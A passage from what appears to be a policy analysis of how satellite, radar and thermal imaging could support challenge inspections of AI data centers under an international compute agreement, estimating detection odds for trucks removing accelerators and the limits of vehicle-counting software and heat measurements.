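| Optical camera | 30 cm commercial; about 10 cm government | No | No | Up to 15 times a day, as one company advertises |
| Synthetic aperture radar | 25 cm | Yes | Mostly | Every few hours in a simulation that pooled radar with optical satellites |
| Thermal infrared | Metres | Yes | No | Less than daily for a single satellite |
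| Moving-target radar | Tracks rather than pictures | Yes | Mostly | Continuous in American plans; unproven in public |

### What companies advertise and what they have shown

Vantor says its 10 imaging satellites can revisit the same location 15 times a day. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* (June 2026) repeats the figure but applies it to high-priority spots. In *Commercial remote sensing* (2025), BlackSky, another American company, claims 35-centimetre images and revisit times under 90 minutes, which works out at 16 or more chances a day. Planet's roughly 200 satellites photograph much of the Earth every day, mostly at lower resolution, so it might have two pictures of a site from the two days before inspectors arrive even if nobody had ordered any. It also has a few sharper satellites, called Pelicans, that customers can direct. HawkEye 360 can revisit most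 places about once an hour, but its satellites detect radio transmissions, and a lorry can probably avoid transmitting strongly enough to be detected.

These figures are claims about how often the satellites could photograph a site. A requesting state would want to know how many usable pictures a company obtained of one site over two ordinary days, but none of the companies appears to have published that number. An advertised average also doesn't show how the passes are spaced. Near 45 degrees latitude, a Legion satellite in a tilted orbit may pass over a site on several successive circuits and then not return for many hours. Crisp, Livadiotti and Roberts (2018), in *A Semi-Analytical Method for Calculating Revisit Time for Satellite Constellations*, instead calculate the maximum revisit time, which is the longest wait between passes. It depends on the site's latitude, the satellites' altitude,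 the tilt of their orbits, how far to the side the sensor can look, and the number and arrangement of satellites. The same service could therefore have quite different gaps between passes over a site in Singapore and one in Norway.

Combining commercial satellite fleets would shorten the gaps between images. *Capabilities of Commercial Satellite Earth Observation Systems and Applications for Nuclear Verification* (Moric, 2022) simulated all 300 commercial optical and radar satellites that were operating in September 2021 with a resolution of five metres or better. Together they could have imaged a suspected missile field in China every few hours. There are more satellites now, so the gaps have probably shrunk. But at five-metre resolution, a lorry is only about three pixels long. The simulation also treats competing companies from several countries as a single fleet, and some of them might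 be unwilling to sell images.

Analysts can end up collecting images much less often than satellites could take them. *Harnessing Satellite Imagery Analysis for CTBT Verification* (Shin, Degtyarev and colleagues, 2025), a presentation to the organisation that is preparing to verify the nuclear test ban, shows a composite of Russia's Novaya Zemlya test site made from 14 radar images taken between December 2023 and March 2024, or about one a week. That rate reflects what the analysts needed and could obtain, so it is weak evidence of what the satellites could have done if someone had ordered an image on every pass. Nobody outside government seems to have ordered every pass over a data center for 48 hours and published the results, although the experiment would be cheap and useful.

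### Government satellites

The largest government fleet belongs to the US National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and operates American spy satellites. The NRO had nearly 200 small satellites in orbit by December 2025, besides its older, more capable ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO’s Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations*. The agency's deputy director said the new fleet had cut the time between collecting and distributing data from hours to "single digit" minutes. He also said the new fleet's less detailed data is easier to share with allies, which would matter if a requesting state wanted to show it to inspectors.

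He gave one figure that is closer to demonstrated performance. The satellites had produced more than 160,000 collections of images and other data since the first launch in 2024, which is probably a few hundred a day worldwide. The fleet was still growing and not yet fully operational, so the current rate may be much higher. Someone would still have to point a satellite at a data center, because the fleet would not record it automatically.

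American officials have also spent years trying to track moving vehicles from orbit, a job done mostly by aircraft until now. In August 2025 the US Space Force said that satellites already in orbit could "enable" this tracking, but that it did not expect to launch dedicated ones until 2028 (Breaking Defense, *Space Force launching sats to ‘enable’ GMTI ahead of mission-dedicated birds*, 2025). The NRO's director has since said that prototypes have shown they can detect and track targets on the ground, and that the agency is ready to begin using this ability operationally (Defense Daily, *More Satellites Allowing NRO To Transition From Demonstrations To Operations*). After a launch in May 2026, the NRO confirmed that its fleet, by then numbering hundreds of satellites, supports the tracking mission (Machi, *NRO Confirms Its LEO-Based Constellation Supports GMTI Mission*, 2026).

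On 31 July the Space Force activated its first squadron for the task. Ayre (2026), in *Space Delta 7 Activates 77th Surveillance Squadron*, an official account, promises "continuous, real-time surveillance" by hundreds of satellites as a future capability. Defense Daily's *U.S. Space Force Pins Hopes on Space-Based Radar Systems*, from September, is more cautious, citing an abandoned effort from the late 1990s and officials' failure to explain why they now consider the problem much closer to a solution. The United States can probably follow some vehicles from orbit some of the time, but no public evidence shows that it can watch one gate continuously for two days.

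China discloses much less. Its government has launched many reconnaissance satellites under the name Yaogan, which state media usually describe as serving land surveys, crop estimates and disaster relief. One of them, Yaogan-41, went into geostationary orbit in December 2023. At that height, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and can observe the same region all day. But Yaogan-41 is about 70 times further away than a Legion satellite, so it would need a telescope about 70 times as wide to take equally sharp pictures. Its images might show a large ship or a new building, but they are unlikely to show a truck at a loading dock. Chinese companies sell sharper images from low orbit, and Göttsche and Glaser list four satellites from one of these companies with a resolution of half a metre. The public does not know how often China's government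 could photograph a data center in another country.

### Aircraft need permission

An aircraft can circle a site for hours, fly below high cloud and carry radar that follows vehicles, but it needs the inspected state's consent. States have sovereignty over the airspace above their territory but not over outer space, so a satellite can pass over a data center without permission. Drones, balloons and solar-powered aircraft that stay in the stratosphere for weeks also need consent. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country at an altitude of roughly 18 kilometres.

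An aircraft can observe a site from outside the border without permission, but only at a shallow angle. From a plane 20 kilometres up and 100 kilometres away, a 15-metre hall hides about 75 metres of ground behind it. This view might be enough to count vehicles on an open road near a coast or a friendly neighbour's border, but it doesn't help with most inland data centers.

Göttsche and Glaser note that if the parties agreed to airborne sensors in advance, as they could in a treaty, each use might not need the inspected party's active cooperation. The flights over Iraq suggest that advance agreement would help only partly, since Iraq kept arguing about notice and routes after the UN had authorised them. But a drone that arrived two hours after notification and stayed until the inspectors came would record far more than any existing satellite fleet.

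### The odds of catching a truck

A simple formula shows how much the gaps matter. Suppose that usable images arrive at random moments, at a known average rate. Divide an event, such as the loading of a truck, into *n* short slices of time. The chance of an image in any one slice is the rate multiplied by the duration of the event, divided by *n*. The chance that every slice passes without an image is (1 − rate × duration / *n*)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−rate × duration) as the slices get shorter. The probability of catching the event at least once is therefore:

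P = 1 − exp(−rate × duration)

If satellites pass over the site six times a day and half the passes are cloud-free, they produce three usable images a day, or 0.125 an hour. An average of 0.5 usable images would then fall within a four-hour loading operation, and the probability that at least one captures it is about 0.39. For a truck that takes five minutes to drive from the dock to a public road, the probability is about 0.01. Hourly passes by an all-weather sensor would raise these probabilities to about 0.98 and 0.08.

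| Event | Three usable images a day | One an hour | One every 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One truck exit, 5 minutes | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| A quick departure, 1 hour | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| A loading operation, 4 hours | 0.39 | 0.98 | Over 0.99 |
| At least one of 50 separate truck exits | 0.41 | 0.98 | Over 0.99 |

The bottom row is more encouraging than the top one because an operator that needs 50 truckloads to empty its halls runs the same small risk of being seen with each load. With hourly images, at least one load would almost certainly be seen. The calculation assumes that the trucks leave at scattered times. If they leave together, as about 100 did at Falluja, the whole convoy might clear the gate in an hour or less. A violator that needs to remove only a few racks runs the risk only once, because it needs only one truck.

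Treating cloud cover on each pass as independent also overstates the chance of getting a usable picture, because bad weather can last for days. Suppose half of all two-day periods are overcast throughout and the rest are clear. The chance of catching the four-hour loading then falls from 39 per cent to about 32 per cent, and the chance of getting no usable picture in two days rises from about 0.25 per cent to 50 per cent. The requesting state can avoid much of this risk by waiting for a good forecast, but at some sites in winter the wait might be long.

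The most important assumption behind the probabilities in the table is that the inspected state can't predict the satellite passes. If it can, the probabilities are too high, and some drop to zero.

### When the inspected state knows the timetable

Satellites follow predictable orbits. Around the time of India's 1998 nuclear tests, U.R. Rao of India's Space Commission said that one could compute which region a satellite would pass over at a given time (article republished in The Week, 2018). Morić and Korda warn that a country could use this to load missiles into silos while no satellite was in view. For anyone with such a timetable, the longest gap between passes matters, not the average, because any shorter activity can fit inside it. If all six passes in the example come in daylight, there is a gap of perhaps 12 hours every night, and an operator that starts loading after dark reduces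 the chance of detection from 0.39 to zero.

India is the best-known case of a government using its knowledge of satellites to hide its activities. In December 1995, American analysts saw preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, and the US ambassador asked India to stop. *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021) reports that he showed Indian officials the satellite images when they asked for evidence. India suspended the preparations, but it had learned which signs had revealed them. In 1998, its crews worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual place before dawn. They also staged activity at a missile range more than a thousand miles away, which reportedly drew satellite surveillance. The explosions on 11 May surprised the US government.

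It isn't clear how much of this success came from knowing when satellites would pass. The Independent reported at the time that analysts thought India had timed its preparations for gaps in American coverage. Geospatial World, a trade publication, reports that the satellites photographed Pokhran only once every six to 24 hours and that Indian scientists knew the schedule. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), a report for Congress, says only that agencies watched the site regularly but not constantly, and that India tried hard to avoid preparations that satellites would readily detect. Ordinary cameras would not have seen crews working at night, even if the crews hadn't known the schedule.

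The Americans also missed evidence they already had. *India able to evade satellites* (Diamond, 1998) reports that the first clear signs of an impending test arrived late on the Sunday night before the explosions, Washington time, when none of the imagery analysts responsible for India was on alert. The analysts had some reason to relax, because India had come close to a second test several times and pulled back, according to the National Security Archive. A retired admiral who reviewed the failure found that the agencies were collecting more images than they could read.

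A challenge inspection should avoid this last problem, because the requesting state can have analysts waiting and every available satellite pointed at the right building. The lesson of 1995 applies more directly, because a state that supports its request with satellite images may repeat the ambassador's mistake.

Adding satellites shortens the gaps between passes, though their orbits remain just as predictable. Morić and Korda say that satellites must image a missile silo at intervals shorter than the time needed to load it, which a 2000 study put at about 12 hours for one large Russian missile. By that test, hourly radar passes would be enough to catch a four-hour loading operation in the open, even if the operator knew exactly when each pass would happen, but they could miss faster departures. Under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in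 February 2026, the inspected party had one hour after an inspection was announced before it had to lock down the base. American inspectors observed that this was often long enough for Russia to move mobile missile launchers out.

Larger fleets also make it harder to hide work by timing it between passes. The inspected state can calculate when a satellite will be overhead, but it usually can't tell where the sensor is pointing, so it has to assume that every pass will photograph the site. If it stops work and hides its trucks for five minutes each time, it loses 75 minutes a day to 15 passes. With a pass every 15 minutes, it loses eight hours a day, and crews can work for only ten minutes at a time. Vantor has announced a fleet that would be able to photograph any place on Earth that often, but Defense One reports that it won't be complete until some time after 2029. If these satellites carry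 only ordinary cameras, the state will still be able to work at night without being photographed by them.

Even if satellites passed every 15 minutes and could see in all weather, they could miss a truck that took five minutes to drive out. Closing that gap would require a fleet of imaging satellites roughly three times as large. Moving-target radar might close it sooner if it works as the Space Force hopes, but probably only for the United States and the allies it shares data with, so everyone else would need a camera near the gate.

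## What can images of vehicles show about an AI data center?

A satellite image can show the number, location and rough type of trucks at a data center at one moment, but not their contents. An analyst arguing that the operator was removing computers has to rely on the number of trucks, their timing and the site's usual traffic.

### What an analyst can pick out

In an image with 30-centimetre pixels, an analyst can count the trailers at a hall's loading docks, note which docks they occupy and usually see whether a tractor (the front part with the engine and cab) is still attached. Companies often leave detached trailers at a dock for days, so an attached tractor is better evidence than a trailer alone that a load is about to leave. If the next image shows a trailer with a different roof at the same dock, at least one truck has come and gone. A queue at the gate suggests that trucks are arriving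 faster than the guards can check them.

Forklifts are harder to identify because one is only about ten pixels long and four wide. An analyst would recognise it mainly from its position next to a truck. Cranes stand out because of their long booms and shadows, but they are weak evidence that racks are being removed, since technicians can roll racks out through a dock. Crews need cranes for chillers, generators and transformers, so a crane more likely means construction or repairs to the cooling plant.

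Some images also show which vehicles are moving. *Vehicle Vectors and Traffic Patterns from Planet Imagery* (Van Etten, 2024) explains that Planet's satellites record red, green and blue light a fraction of a second apart, so a moving vehicle leaves a small rainbow-coloured smear. The length of the smear gives the vehicle's speed, to within about 30 per cent, and the order of the colours gives its direction. In Planet's half-metre images, a truck leaving a gate at 10 kilometres an hour would produce a smear about three pixels long. In its daily three-metre images, the same truck would shift by less than one pixel, too little to notice.

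Radar can reveal traffic that no image caught. Each radar pixel records the strength of the echo and also its phase, meaning the point the wave had reached in its cycle when it returned. If a satellite images the same ground twice from almost the same position, a computer can measure how well the two sets of echoes, s₁ and s₂, match across a small patch:

γ = |Σ s₁s₂*| / √(Σ|s₁|² × Σ|s₂|²)

The asterisk marks the complex conjugate, which makes the sum depend on the difference between the two phases. The result, called coherence, is close to 1 if the surface has not changed and falls towards 0 if something has rearranged it by even a centimetre or so. Truck tyres can disturb gravel or bare earth that much, so a drop in coherence along a track suggests that vehicles used it between the two passes.

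A loss of coherence between two radar images can show that vehicles disturbed the ground between the two passes, whereas an ordinary image records only one moment. But most roads at a finished data center are paved, and hard asphalt keeps no tyre marks and returns a weak radar echo. Rain and growing plants also lower coherence, and the satellite may take days to return to the same position. The method would work best on unpaved storage yards and temporary tracks, and it could not show how many trucks passed or when.

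### How accurately software counts vehicles

A requesting state will probably use software to count vehicles if it watches many sites or wants counts from years of archived images. There are already many candidate sites. Epoch AI's public database *AI Data Centers* covered 75 in August 2026.

*Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) defines precision and recall, which researchers usually report to describe two kinds of error. Precision is the share of the software's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. The F1 score combines them as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and a perfect score is 1.

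Trucks are difficult to detect in satellite images. *Scalable Dynamic Origin-Destination Demand Estimation Enhanced by High-Resolution Satellite Imagery Data* (2025), a study of traffic in Pittsburgh, tested its software on 30-centimetre images in which people had labelled 1,177 trucks. The software reported 1,127, close to the labelled total, but only 369 of them were real. It missed 808 trucks and reported 758 that didn't exist, so its precision was 0.33 and its recall 0.31.

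The table compares these results with Van Etten's, which come from two types of Planet satellite.

| Images | Object | F1 score | Error in the total count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm, Pittsburgh study's test set | Trucks | 0.32 | 4% too low |
| 30 cm, Pittsburgh study's test set | Cars | 0.64 | 6% too high |
| 50 cm, Planet SkySat | Parked cars | 0.39 | 3% too high |
| 50 cm, Planet SkySat | Moving cars | 0.81 | 2% too high |
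| 3 m, PlanetScope | Moving trucks | 0.49 | 7% too low |
| 3 m, PlanetScope | Moving cars | 0.28 | 15% too low |

The totals are much better than the F1 scores because missed vehicles and false detections roughly cancel out. Totals are good enough for a traffic planner who wants to know how busy a road is, but an inspector comparing one image with the inspected state's exit log needs reliable individual detections, because a false one could make an honest log look forged. Van Etten, who works for Planet, calls his F1 scores poor and attributes them to the small set of about 2,200 labelled cars.

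Some errors in the Pittsburgh study may come from its labels, which came from a public collection called xView. Kaack, Chen and Morgan (2019), in *Truck Traffic Monitoring with Satellite Images*, rejected the same collection because they found its truck labels too inaccurate, and labelled more than 5,000 trucks themselves. Their software still counted too few trucks in most of its test images. When they applied software trained on American highways to a Brazilian one, it missed many more, apparently because Brazilian truck cabs are boxier. Training it on about 2,000 local trucks helped somewhat. A requesting state would also need to train its software on trucks from the country it was watching.

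Kaack and colleagues wanted to measure road traffic, so they did not label a truck docked at a building if only its trailer was visible. Software trained on their labels would learn to ignore the docked trailers that matter most here.

*Estimating the Impact of COVID-19 on Travel Demand in Houston Area* (Pachika, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better figure, an average accuracy of 90 per cent. But the study counted cars, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate missed vehicles from false detections. None of these studies tested software on trucks at a data center, so a requesting state should use the software to find images worth examining and have a person confirm any finding before showing it to inspectors.

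### Removing 10,000 accelerators

Suppose an agreement limits how many accelerators (specialised AI chips) a site may hold, and an operator has 10,000 too many. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, introduced in 2024, holds 72 accelerators in one rack, so 10,000 would fill about 139 racks. If each truck carries ten racks, the operator needs 14 truckloads to move them.

Ten racks per truck is a cautious assumption. Nvidia's rack weighs about 1.36 tonnes, and manufacturers' data sheets give its size as roughly 60 centimetres wide, 1.1 metres deep and 2.2 metres tall. A large American truck can carry about 20 tonnes, so it reaches its weight limit at 14 racks, with plenty of floor space left. Loading to that limit would cut the number of trips to ten, but an operator might prefer lighter loads because of packing materials and the risk of damage.

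The operator also doesn't have to take whole racks. Each rack holds its accelerators in 18 removable trays, four to a tray, and technicians could pull out the trays and leave the cabinets, power equipment and cabling behind. They could also take just the circuit boards, each of which holds two accelerators. The tray and board weights below are assumptions, and the last column allows 20 tonnes per truck except in the first row.

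| What the operator removes | Number | Weight of each | Total weight | Truckloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole racks, ten to a truck | 139 | 1.36 tonnes | 189 tonnes | 14 |
| Whole racks, up to the weight limit | 139 | 1.36 tonnes | 189 tonnes | 10 |
| Trays only | 2,500 | 35 kg | 88 tonnes | 5 |
| Boards only | 5,000 | 5 kg | 25 tonnes | 2 |

The time needed is less certain, because it depends on the crew and how carefully it treats the equipment. If a team of four takes two hours to shut down a rack, drain its coolant, disconnect it and move it to the dock, ten teams would finish 139 racks in about 28 hours. If loading and securing a truck's ten racks takes another two hours, and the crew loads each truck as soon as its racks are ready, the first truck would leave four hours after notification and the last after 30. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's slowest timetable, the inspected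 state has to start logging exits at hour 24, by which time 11 of the 14 trucks would have left.

Pulling trays could be quicker. At ten minutes a tray, the same 40 people would need a little over ten hours. Stripping out the boards might take another 20 minutes a tray, bringing the total to about 31 hours, which still fits within the 48 hours before inspectors reach an undeclared site. So a competent operator would probably send out five truckloads rather than 14. Inspectors would notice the empty slots left in the racks unless the operator had something to put in them.

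Loading trucks more slowly gives satellites more chances to photograph the work, but each image would probably look less unusual. If the crew loads one truck every two hours, there is a truck at the dock for 28 hours. With three usable images a day at random times, the formula for satellite coverage gives a 97 per cent chance of at least one image during loading, but each image would show a single truck at a dock, which is unremarkable. If the crew instead collects all the racks indoors and then loads four trucks at a time, the job takes eight hours and the chance of an image falls to 63 per cent. But that image would show four trucks at once, which might be well outside the site's normal pattern. A patient operator would choose the slower method despite the higher chance of being photographed.

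Larger removals are harder to spread out over time. xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis has about 200,000 accelerators. At the same density and ten racks a truck, emptying a site of that size would take 278 truckloads, or more than three weeks at one truck every two hours. Monitoring docks therefore works much better against emptying a very large site than against hiding five per cent of its chips.

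### Ordinary traffic

Data centers regularly receive food, spare parts, diesel and packaging, and they also replace their computers. A site with 200,000 accelerators that replaces them every five years would send out 40,000 a year, or about 56 truckloads, and receive a similar number. Spread evenly, this is about one truck a week in each direction. But an operator would more likely replace a whole hall at once, and a legitimate replacement of 10,000 accelerators would require 14 outgoing truckloads, the same number as removing 10,000 illegal ones. Deliveries of new racks at about the same time would support the innocent explanation, although the analyst couldn't see inside those trucks either.

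Construction is a bigger problem because it can bring trucks, cranes and forklifts to a site every day for years. An October 2025 image of Colossus showed an unpaved lot with what were probably mobile containers, although the data center was already running. Google's Omaha site is also operating, and Epoch AI estimates that it will grow from the equivalent of 199,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators to 904,000 by the third quarter of 2028. At an expanding site like this, an extra 14 trucks over two days might not stand out.

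An analyst can use a baseline to estimate how unusual a truck count is. Suppose that images of a quiet site show an average of one truck at the docks, and that trucks come and go independently. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, four or more trucks would appear in about 2 per cent of images. If construction raised the average to three trucks, that share would rise to 35 per cent. An image of four trucks would therefore be a reasonable ground for suspicion when the site is normally quiet, but worthless as one during construction.

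Even at the quiet site, one unusual image is weak evidence if the requesting state has taken many. With ten images, there is a 17 per cent chance that at least one shows four or more trucks even if traffic is normal. The chance is probably higher, because trucks often arrive in groups. The state would do better to compare the whole set of images with ordinary two-day periods than to pick out the busiest image.

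The baseline needs many images. Epoch AI's page for the Omaha site had five high-resolution images, the latest from May 2026. Suppose all five showed quiet docks. If the docks are busy a fraction p of the time, the chance of five quiet images is (1 − p)⁵, which stays above 5 per cent until p reaches 0.45. Five quiet images are therefore compatible with docks that are busy almost half the time. A hundred quiet images would lower that limit to 3 per cent.

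The Houston study also had few images, with 127 of eight places, or about 16 each. It found on average 30 per cent fewer cars in 2020 than in 2019, but Pachika and colleagues warn that having only a few images a year makes their counts uncertain. A pandemic is also a much larger disturbance than a few trucks. Van Etten had daily images of central Khartoum for two and a half months, and his counts of moving vehicles changed noticeably when civil war broke out in April 2023. The daily images gave him a useful baseline, but he was counting traffic across 280 square kilometres, not at one gate.

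Baseline images also need to come from the same hours and days of the week as those in the pre-arrival interval. Kaack and colleagues estimate a road's average daily truck traffic from a snapshot by dividing the number of trucks on a stretch of road by the time it takes to drive it, then adjusting for the hour, weekday and month. Sundays were particularly difficult to adjust for because Germany keeps most trucks off the road that day and other places don't. One snapshot also reveals little about a short access road. A truck travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in one minute, so before any adjustment, one truck on a 500-metre road implies 60 an hour, while an empty road implies none.

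Taking more images won't reveal what the trucks are carrying. Trucks that deliver equipment normally leave empty, so an operator could use them to remove equipment without adding any trips. It could also increase deliveries months before it expected an inspection, so that the baseline already included enough trucks to hide a removal. Outsiders watched Fordow far more closely than they would watch most data centers, and images of the trucks there still didn't show what was inside. Repeated images might establish that 14 trucks left a site that usually sees two, and an analyst could reasonably suspect a removal. But somebody would have to open a truck, follow it to its destination, or find the empty slots where the equipment had been to establish what the trucks carried.

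### Construction is easier to see than operations

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is the most direct public test of what optical images show at AI data centers. It examines one site under construction and one in operation.

The first is a 100-megawatt data center that Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 Khazna announced that work had begun, and a satellite image from the day before showed disturbed ground and the outline of the site. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete. But an image from earlier that month showed large areas with unfinished foundations, and the metal frame was only nearing completion in August. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Even so, a few images were enough to cast doubt on the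 company's account, because a half-built hall looks different from a finished one and remains half-built for months.

At Colossus, the operating site, the study identifies cooling equipment, substations, generators and gas turbines. Counting the turbines is a simple way to test compliance with a rule. According to the study, the permits offered to xAI in 2024 covered 15 temporary turbines, but photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 by April 2025. The company later removed some, and a satellite image from that October showed 12, fewer than the 15 it was by then allowed. Turbines are much easier to monitor than accelerators because they stand outdoors and take time to move.

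The study concludes that optical imagery is better for tracking construction than ongoing operations. A running data center changes little on the outside, and recent images are harder for outside researchers to obtain than old ones. The study says that vehicles are "by themselves not significant indicators of activity" and only show that staff are probably there. It suggests that a large building with trucks and loading areas but no power or cooling equipment is probably a warehouse.

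A requesting state could overcome the shortage of recent images by buying new ones. According to the study, a new high-resolution image costs between hundreds and several thousand dollars, so a hundred might cost a few hundred thousand dollars at most, which is a lot for a campaign group but not for a government. More images would make unusual traffic easier to spot, but the computers would still be indoors, which is the other problem the study identifies.

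Two AI policy researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, raised the same concern in late 2024. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, they argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power because they reveal little about how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much electricity they use. The study accepts that optical images cannot show the chips, but argues that satellite images can still verify visible infrastructure and construction progress and support broad estimates of capacity.

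Both sides can be right, because they are judging different uses. The study is persuasive about finding an undeclared data center or estimating its size. Heim and Pilz's objection matters more in the two days after notification, because an operator can remove thousands of chips without changing a building, a substation or a cooling tower.

According to the study, images taken before the roof goes on may show how many rows of racks the builders planned for, which would help inspectors notice if a hall held fewer than expected. This only works if somebody ordered the images in time, and the operator might have changed the layout since.

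Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic, writing in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that commercial satellites with sub-metre resolution could identify "the movement of computing equipment". They cite a source for the resolution but give no example of anyone recognising computers in transit. At 30-centimetre resolution, a bare rack standing in the open would cover about two pixels by four, too few to distinguish it from a crate or a cabinet of electrical parts. A government satellite with 10-centimetre resolution would show the rack more clearly, but still only its top.

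The claim is more plausible if it means that satellites could detect trucks and an analyst could infer that they carried computers. That inference would need other evidence, such as a tip from an employee or empty racks. Wasil and colleagues treat remote sensing as one of ten methods and discuss ways to evade it, such as underground data centers and hidden cooling systems. Hiding computers in a closed truck would cost less than either.

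### What never appears in the picture

Many ordinary loading docks seal the back of the trailer against the wall to keep out the weather, so workers can load racks without bringing them outdoors. A covered dock that fits the whole truck hides the truck too, except while it drives in and out, which may take a few minutes. An operator that wanted more privacy could also put up a canopy between the hall and the trucks. A canopy built after notification would be suspicious, but one that had been there for years would be part of the baseline.

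Passenger cars are visible but hard to interpret. Under the Convention's rules, inspectors could not search them, and hundreds might leave a large site together at shift changes. A car with room for 300 kilograms of cargo could carry 60 of the boards in the example above, which hold 120 accelerators, so 84 car journeys could remove all 10,000 accelerators without any trucks. This would be risky because the equipment is fragile and very expensive. Storage drives are much easier to carry out, and files that leave over the network need no vehicle.

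## What does heat show about an AI data center's activity?

A data center has to release its computers' heat outdoors, or the chips would soon overheat. A thermal image can therefore show whether a large site is running, and sometimes which of its halls are. It is much less likely to show how heavily the computers are being used, and it can't show what they are computing.

### From the racks to the open air

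The physics is a simple balance. Let P be the electrical power entering the site, Q the rate at which heat leaves it, and C the energy needed to warm the site's water, metal and air by one degree. The temperature T inside then changes according to

C × dT/dt = P − Q

When the temperature is steady, the heat leaving the site (Q) equals its total power use (P), so anyone who could measure all of that heat would know P. P is typically about 1.3 times the IT load, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

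AI computers concentrate this heat. A rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a typical rack elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Most data centers still blow cold air through their racks and pass the heat to a loop of chilled water. Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data center operators, expects racks approaching 150 kilowatts to need liquid cooling for all or nearly all of their heat. Whether air or liquid cools the racks, a liquid usually carries the heat to equipment outdoors.

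Air-cooled chillers are large refrigerators that use a compressor to push heat from the water loop into the outside air. Dry coolers have no compressor and pump the warm liquid through finned coils. Both use fans to blow the heat away. Removing 100 MW of heat takes about 5,500 cubic metres of air a second if the air warms by 15 °C. That air is almost transparent at the wavelengths thermal sensors use, so an image shows the warm coils, fans and casings rather than the air carrying the heat.

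Evaporative cooling towers are harder to interpret because most of the heat leaves in the vapor, not from a hot surface. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.45 megajoules, so rejecting 100 MW wholly by evaporation takes about 41 kilograms of water a second, or nearly 150 tonnes an hour. On a hot, dry day a tower can cool water to below the air temperature, so at noon a tower at full capacity might look cooler than the car park beside it.

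### The visible parts of a cooling tower

The US government has studied this problem because factories that make nuclear material also need cooling. *Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)* (Aleman and Garrett, 2015) describes software that estimates the heat output of cooling towers from thermal images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, sponsored the work.

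The software covers a common industrial design in which a fan at the top draws air past falling water. An overhead sensor can detect radiation from the throat (the opening that the fan blows through), the shroud (the cylinder around the fan) and the deck (the tower's flat top). The throat gives the best clue to the exhaust air's temperature, but remote sensors usually can't separate it from the other surfaces. The software therefore works with an average:

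T = a₁T₁ + a₂T₂ + a₃T₃ + …

Each *a* is the share of the view that one surface takes up, and the *T* beside it is that surface's temperature. The software starts with an estimate of the temperature of the water entering the tower, calculates the average that the sensor should record, and adjusts the estimate until the calculation matches the image. It then calculates how much heat the tower is releasing. In addition to the image, the analyst has to supply the weather, the water flow and the tower's dimensions.

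When a tower is viewed from more than about 45 degrees off vertical, the shroud typically hides the throat completely, and Aleman and Garrett warn that an estimate from the shroud and solid deck alone is much less certain. Some towers spread their hot water over open trays on the deck, which should improve the estimate. *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers* (2009) explains that the water vapor above the tower and the shape of the tower's interior also distort the reading. The software corrects for such effects using simulations of 32,400 combinations of temperature, humidity, viewing angle and other conditions.

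A warm tower may also be releasing little heat. According to Aleman and Garrett, suspected weapons sites often run their towers for long periods with the fans off and warm water still circulating. At one tower at the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear complex, the water cooled by an average of 3.2 °C with the fan on and 0.8 °C with it off, so at the same water flow the tower would have released a quarter as much heat with the fan off. An analyst who judged the tower's activity by its surface warmth could easily overestimate it.

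### Why the size of a pixel matters

Suppose a cooling array 20 metres square is 15 °C warmer than its surroundings. The array fills 400 of the 10,000 square metres in a pixel 100 metres wide, or 4 per cent, so it raises the pixel's average temperature by about 0.04 × 15 = 0.6 °C. If the array's excess temperature falls by a fifth, the pixel cools by only 0.12 °C, whereas sunshine can warm a dark roof by tens of degrees.

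| Thermal sensor | Pixel width | Number of pixels the array fills | Most that the array can warm one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODIS, on NASA satellites | 1 km | 0.0004 | 0.006 °C |
| Landsat 8, a US public satellite | 100 m | 0.04 | 0.6 °C |
| Multispectral Thermal Imager, a US research satellite | 20 m | 1 | 15 °C, or 3.75 °C if the array straddles four pixels equally |
| HotSat-2, a British commercial satellite | 3.5 m | About 33 | 15 °C |

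Public satellites do better with a very large site. A strip of chillers 20 metres wide running across a Landsat pixel would fill a fifth of the pixel and raise its temperature reading by 3 °C. An analyst with earlier images might notice that on a clear night, but would still struggle to tell from Landsat which part of the site had gone idle.

Coarse images can also suggest heat from computers where there may be none. A study using NASA satellite data found that land temperatures rose by an average of about 2 °C after data centers opened. Masley argues on his personal blog that the effect isn't real. There is good reason for doubt, because replacing a field with roofs and tarmac makes the ground hotter by day even if every server is off.

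HotSat-2 removes much of the dilution. Its 3.5-metre pixels are small enough to compare one row of chillers with the next in the same image, under the same weather. This is probably its most useful capability at a data center, because a cold row beside a warm one is easier to explain than a change between two nights. Cooling towers are still difficult to measure. The fans on some of Google's towers in Omaha are 5.5 metres across, so at most one HotSat-2 pixel would fit wholly inside each throat. Even with this sensor, the sharpest in the table, an analyst would mostly get pixels that average the throat, shroud and deck.

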